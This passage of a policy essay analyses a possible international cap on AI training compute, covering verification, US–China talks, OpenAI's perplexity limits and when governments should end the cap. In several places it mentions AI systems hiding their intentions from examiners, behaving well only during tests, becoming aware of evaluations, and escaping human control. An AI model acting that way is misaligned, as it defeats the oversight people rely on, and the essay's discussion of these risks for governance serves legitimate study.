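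Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The registration limit in MIRI's draft is 16 H100s, roughly 600 times smaller. A small site looks like many ordinary buildings and employs few people who might talk. Informants and sales records could still expose some small sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding them to be the first part of verification to fail. They also find that existing proposals give this problem less attention than guarding declared chips. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles, and it excludes violations that use consumer graphics cards.

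If hardware development took as long as the estimates Ansari cites, meters built into chips would not be widespread for five and a half to eight years. An agreement like the one in Gan's example would fail long before then. Monitoring in its first years would depend on people, cameras and external sensors, and governments would have to halve the cost of these methods within 18.9 months for cooperation to continue until month 31.8. Governments could start testing the equipment in their own data centers before any agreement exists.

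### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day but called the dialogue an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November.

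For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and probably assign technical staff to the work. These habits would be useful for a later treaty, but treaty inspectors would also have to find what a government wants to hide, not just review the accidents it volunteers.

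Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges might eventually help them write a common definition of a dangerous model. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting.

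Bessent said afterward that Trump and Xi had reached one new understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a text or inspectors, the understanding gives neither side a way to check whether the other is complying.

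Trump also called at least minimal safeguards positive, but said he and Xi had not discussed what they would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In a speech during the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad.

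So far the two governments have announced nothing about counting chips, inspecting data centers or limiting training. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether a temporary deal uses up the will for a lasting one

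Some people who want a lasting agreement fear that a temporary one would take its place. One of Plan A's authors has warned that slowing down too early could use up the political will for a later pause. Leaders can claim credit for a weak deal as soon as they sign it, while stricter inspections and limits on chip sales would bring new fights with companies and the military. A failed cap could do even more damage, because opponents would cite it as proof that AI agreements do not work.

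Nuclear arms control gives both sides of this argument some support. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze their missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller treaty. It led to a successor, SALT II, but only in 1979, and the US Senate never approved that treaty, though both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. The interim agreement also didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added thousands of warheads while the launchers stayed frozen. A cap that limited training runs but let chips accumulate would leave a similar gap, and seven years of negotiation would be far too long under any version of Gan's example in which the number of chips keeps growing.

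However, holding out for a permanent agreement would require both governments to accept intrusive inspections from the start, before either had seen how they worked, and to set limits on chips that nobody had counted. If they were unlikely to agree to those terms, refusing a temporary deal would save political will that might never be used. The objection that a temporary deal uses up political will is strongest against a deal with no inspections, which would take up leaders' attention without producing the records or experience that a later agreement needs.

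Short, renewable terms would not avoid the choice. A follower that needs 12 months to catch up cannot overtake the leader during a ten-month pause, because the leader restarts first. But after a year of growth in compute, the next term would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and the one after that shorter than about 6.5 months. A cheater would also carry its secret progress from one term into the next. The leader would therefore be safe only if it was really prepared to restart at each renewal, which would make it harder for either side to treat the agreement as permanent.

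A temporary cap has a better chance of leading to a lasting agreement if its original text includes inspections, a limit on chips and a rising budget for monitoring. In the example, the monitoring needed grows by about 70 percent in the first 18 months, while the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Legislators asked later for a bigger budget might therefore see no reason to approve it.

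## Exit conditions and the charge of mere postponement

If no lasting agreement replaces a cap, governments must either lift it deliberately or wait for it to fail. Critics object that supporters rarely explain how governments would decide to lift it. If nobody can say what would make lifting it safe, the cap stays until it fails. Governments then face the same decision as at the start, but they have used up the political will that produced the cap, and the chips and algorithms accumulated in the meantime may make the race faster. On this view, a cap only postpones the danger and may add to it.

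### Who has made the charge

One contributor to the 2023 debate on pausing AI estimated that the resources needed to build a catastrophic AI shrink about 3.3-fold a year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. In this account, somebody would eventually build the AI anyway, either because another policy had replaced the pause or because the cap had fallen so low that someone ignored it. The contributor preferred a conditional pause, with an exit condition set from the start. It would begin when tests showed that a model was dangerous and end when its developer could show that the danger was under control.

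Others doubted that anyone could meet such a condition. Many supporters of a pause fear above all that an AI will hide its intentions, even from people who examine it closely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023), not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's draft, did not expect companies to prove their systems safe within six months, and was "doubtful that it could be met in decades". A year later, a commenter on another forum post asked supporters of a pause to state their conditions for resuming, and saw no definition of aligned behavior that everyone involved accepted.

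Some replies to Plan A come close to conceding that it only buys time. One commenter, who wants much stricter limits, wrote that delay gives people more time to come up with a miracle, and that he probably couldn't guess what it would be. Another defended the plan on narrower grounds. Plan A predicts that the treaty will eventually fall apart, so in his view it aims to slow AI only as far as this helps alignment research catch up.

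When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he asked the industry to make "wise use of the time we gain". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run companies. He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would know that it could not. Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part.

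Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban needs no exit condition, but it would have to remain effective despite the same improvements in algorithms that weaken a temporary cap.

### What supporters can answer

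Waiting could show governments how hard alignment is, but this helps only if somebody can still act on the answer. If researchers discover in the fifth year that the problem is much harder than they had hoped, governments that can extend the cap or insist on safer designs would benefit greatly from knowing. But if inspectors can no longer enforce the cap, developers may race whatever the researchers say. Waiting also teaches people little if the important evidence can come only from models that the cap forbids, which MIRI expects to be the case for the hardest problems.

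Governments can also prepare without knowing how the cap will end. Respirators, disconnected power-plant controllers and reporting laws would be useful after either an orderly exit or a breakdown. This seems a solid answer for pandemics and cyberattacks, but such preparations would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control, which is the danger that worries many supporters most. The argument also doesn't justify a cap where governments could finish preparing without one.

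A delay may be good for people alive today even if it changes nothing else, mainly if superintelligence would not greatly lengthen their lives. Suppose a person would live another 40 years with or without advanced AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent. That person would live another 24 years on average if they faced the risk now, and 26.4 if they faced it six years later. But if the cap's breakdown raised the risk above 47 percent, the person would have been better off without the cap. Anyone who relies on this argument also accepts the critics' description of the cap as a postponement.

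Finally, governments could write the exit plan while the cap is in force, when they would have inspectors and more time. But they might put it off as public alarm fades, and the country that expects to lose a renewed race would have a reason to stall. Negotiators took seven years to replace the five-year American–Soviet interim agreement on missiles. Supporters could better answer the charge of mere postponement if the original treaty required governments to finish writing the exit test by, say, the end of the second year, while researchers still had time to pass it.

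### Five ways to end a cap

| Exit | Who decides | Evidence needed | How someone could game it | If it is unmet when enforcement weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, as in Plan A | Negotiators, in advance | None | Prepare secretly for a sprint on the day | The cap may break before the date |
| Safety standard, as in MIRI's draft | Probably the United States and China | Years of demonstrated success in alignment | Pick easy tests, or train models to pass them | Governments must tighten enforcement or give up |
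| Limits that rise with safeguards, as OpenAI proposes | Unsettled | A safety milestone for each limit | Improve models in ways the measure misses | One company passes the limit and others follow |
| Handover to trusted AI systems | Whoever controls those systems | Strong evidence that they are trustworthy | The AI behaves well only during tests | Governments may trust the best system they have |
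| Lasting treaty | The member governments | A record of compliance | Hide chips while appearing to comply | The interim cap breaks with no replacement |

With a fixed end date, no one has to judge whether the conditions for restarting have been met. A fixed date also weakens the temptation to cheat near the end, because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarts. But a treaty that copied Plan A's date would let development restart in 2040 even if alignment research had gone badly.

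Anthropic is trying out an exit condition that combines a date with a safety check. It will postpone its next model's main training run again if it considers the safety and security improvements insufficient by January 2027, Mynavi News reports. However, the company itself judges whether the improvements are sufficient, and Amodei presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

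A safety standard addresses the actual danger, but somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough. A reader told Matthew Barnett that a decades-long pause would be worth it for a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe. If the risk is otherwise 40 percent, the pause would lower the overall risk to 36 percent. A longtermist would wait decades for that four-point reduction, but many people alive today would not live to see the result.

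The governments judging whether MIRI's standard had been met would also be rivals. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Each government might accept or reject a test result depending on whether it expected to win the race that followed.

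A handover would let trusted AI systems do the remaining safety research and perhaps decide when to build stronger ones. People would first have to show that these systems deserved trust, which is a large part of the problem the delay was meant to solve. This might be easier to show for systems near human level than for a superintelligence, because experts could still check some of their work. But a falling cap would forbid training such systems, so they would have to exist before it began. One commenter on Plan A suggests copying the minds of wise people into computers and trusting the copies instead, but nobody knows how to do that.

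Replacing the cap with a lasting treaty would require no breakthrough in alignment. But it would postpone the question of when to lift the limits, because the new treaty would also need an exit condition unless governments meant it to be permanent. Nuclear testing offers a partly encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed, yet in 1963 all three signed a ban on tests above ground and under water that is still in force. So governments can reach a lasting agreement even after a temporary one has broken down, though a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is far easier to detect than a hidden training run.

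### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 calls for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and for developers to have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. The limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in the safeguards grew. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

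OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, where lower scores are better. It tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a probability of about 50 percent.

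This kind of limit would not have to fall every year, because the model's score directly reflects better algorithms. For a similar reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better guide for pacing than compute alone.

A limit on a model's score would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips from outside but need access to the model to measure its score. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculated them on its own internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki admits that developers use different test data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its score. A company could therefore stop just short of the limit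 and work on step-by-step reasoning instead. It could also leave out some material that the test covers and add it in later training.

Pachocki wants developers to respect the first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior much better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but models may advance too quickly for it to keep up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested. He also thinks many better training methods could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that AI's help with safety would fully keep up. If he is right, holding capability constant would be valuable, because monitors would not have to catch up with models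 that keep improving.

He wants an industry standard that starts with this one limit and states what developers must achieve before they exceed it. A framework for later limits would follow. This is a reasonable way to write an exit plan during a delay, but so far the plan has no number for the first limit and no agreed test for when developers may exceed it.

It is also unclear who would decide. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but InfoCom notes that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman describes the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). One such detail is whose confidence counts. AI companies know most about their own safeguards, but they also profit from passing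 each limit.

Amodei would give the decision to a qualified agency, which could block a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability unless the company's safety had improved to match. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to a cap on compute but also gives no figures. The agency would still depend heavily on what companies told it. Mowshowitz does not see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

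### When the test is unmet in year five

Suppose governments expect a cap to last six years, because by then the compute needed for a dangerous system will have fallen to the enforcement floor. By year five, nobody has passed the alignment test. Governments can keep the cap until it fails and hope that researchers succeed in the last year, or they can end it themselves while inspectors can still do their work.

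In a managed exit, both countries would restart on an agreed date, raise the limit in steps and test the new models after each increase. They would keep the inspections and the chip records. A higher limit is easier to enforce, because anyone breaking it needs a larger cluster. Small hidden runs would still escape the inspectors, but they would fall further behind the models that companies could train legally.

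The earlier example assumed a risk of catastrophe of 15 percent after an orderly exit and 40 percent after a breakdown. Assume the first figure requires passing the test, and that a managed exit without passing it carries a risk of 30 percent. If p is the chance that researchers pass the test before the cap breaks, holding on is better when

15p + 40(1 − p) < 30

This is true only if p is above 40 percent. Five years without success suggest a lower figure. Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives one in seven for the sixth year. Keeping the cap would then leave a risk of about 36 percent, six points more than a managed exit. The rule does not account for how close researchers are to success, so officials should use a higher figure when they are close, for example if four of the test's five parts are already complete.

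The managed exit might also turn into a race. If that happened half the time, and the race carried the same 40 percent risk as a breakdown, the average risk would be 35 percent, still slightly lower than the risk of holding on. If the chance of a race were above 64 percent, holding on would be better.

A managed exit is harder the more unused progress has piled up. In the earlier example, five years of limits on training, research and chips left enough unused progress for a 16-fold jump in effective compute. If governments let effective compute double every three months, companies would use up that progress in a year. Under a cap on training runs alone, the jump was 14,000-fold, and at the same pace it would take almost three and a half years. Both countries would have to keep to the schedule that whole time, so a managed exit is much more realistic if the cap limited chips and research from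 the start.

Officials would rarely know that exactly one year was left. If the danger is political and the risk of breakdown constant, a cap expected to last six years at the start can still expect another six in year five. The chance of a breakdown in the next year would be only about 15 percent. Waiting a year and then starting a managed exit if the test was still unmet would leave a risk of 29.4 percent, marginally better than starting at once. With these numbers, officials should begin the exit when they think the chance of a breakdown within a year is above about 21 percent. (This leaves out whatever else safety researchers would learn in the extra year, which would favor waiting a little longer.)

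Someone who expects disaster from any restart without a solution should keep the cap for longer. If the risk of disaster is 95 percent after a breakdown, 90 percent after a managed exit, and 15 percent after passing the test, keeping the cap is better whenever the chance of passing is above about 6 percent. MIRI would probably reason this way, and would rather spend the last year strengthening enforcement than preparing to restart.

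Announcing a managed exit in advance could also undermine the test, because companies that expected governments to waive the test in year five would have less reason to help anyone pass it earlier. Governments could instead base the decision to exit on how well enforcement is working, not on a date. For example, they could have an independent team hide small clusters and start the exit once inspectors failed to find most of them.

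### The fear that a cap never ends

Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that a pause might be impossible to end. In 2023 he put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that society would legally delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might do this openly, as many have with human cloning. They might make the rules so strict that development became nearly impossible, as he thinks happened to American nuclear power, whose capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Or they might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

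He expected a temporary pause to continue by default, since nobody could prove a new system safe. A growing overhang would make governments more afraid to lift the pause. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were might also keep it going for reasons unrelated to safety.

Barnett thought the costs of a pause would grow with time, as people missed out on cures and much greater wealth, while the benefits of further delay shrank. By one estimate of the human brain's computing power, it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's opening limit and cost roughly $1 million in 2023. He calculated that even if governments made hardware much more expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down within about a decade. He also thought that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades might require a global police state,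 and he worried that the distrust it created would outlast the pause.

OpenAI's leaders once held a similar view. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. In November 2026, the company wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

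Others in the 2023 debate thought Barnett exaggerated the surveillance problem. One argued that governments could ban AI research and better chips, then monitor large research groups and published papers, which would be far easier than watching everyone. Another expected countries to drop the pause rather than accept totalitarian rule. That seems likely for most democracies, though Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies.

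Barnett's fear applies less to a limit on training runs than to the measures around it. In the worked example with a g of 3, the limit stops working after 8.4 years, even if officials want to keep it. Restrictions on research and chips could make the limit last much longer, but a government could keep its powers over researchers after the danger had passed. Barnett did not consider a permanent end to AI development particularly plausible. More than three years after he wrote, no government has imposed even a short pause, so the cap failing too early seems the more pressing problem.

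### Whether the cap should lapse or continue by default

A treaty could let the cap lapse unless governments renewed it, or keep it in force until they agreed to lift it. Current proposals include both kinds of rule. Amodei wants a 60- to 90-day wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor, and that wait would end unless an agency extended it. OpenAI's first limit would stay in force until developers reached the monitoring milestone.

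If the cap lapses by default, either of the two leading countries can end it by refusing to renew. Frequent votes make this more likely. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing, a cap with yearly votes would have a 39 percent chance of lasting ten years, compared with 90 percent for a cap with a single vote after five years. Each vote would also give both countries a date to prepare for, and a dispute over trade or Taiwan could end the cap even if nothing about AI had changed.

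If the cap continues by default, either country can keep it in force by refusing to lift it. Suppose researchers have passed the safety test, and each government has an even chance of agreeing to resume in any given year. Both would agree in one year out of four, so the cap would last an average of four more years after it had served its purpose. A country that was behind in AI might refuse for much longer, although the leading country could always withdraw.

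If a renewal vote failed, the limit could also rise by one step instead of ending. If that step doubled the permitted compute, companies could train somewhat stronger models but could not use all the stored progress at once. They would still have a reason to lobby against each renewal, but inspectors would stay in place and governments could restore the old limit at the next vote.

It makes sense to set different exit conditions for a falling compute cap and the powers around it. The cap should probably continue until governments lift it, because better algorithms will make it ineffective anyway, and an accidental lapse could start a race. Powers to restrict research and monitor researchers could last indefinitely, so those should lapse unless legislators renew them. Losing the research restrictions would make the cap ineffective sooner, however. In the example, if restrictions that had halved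 the logarithmic rate of progress lapsed at the start of year five, the cap would remain effective for about 10.4 years instead of 16.8.
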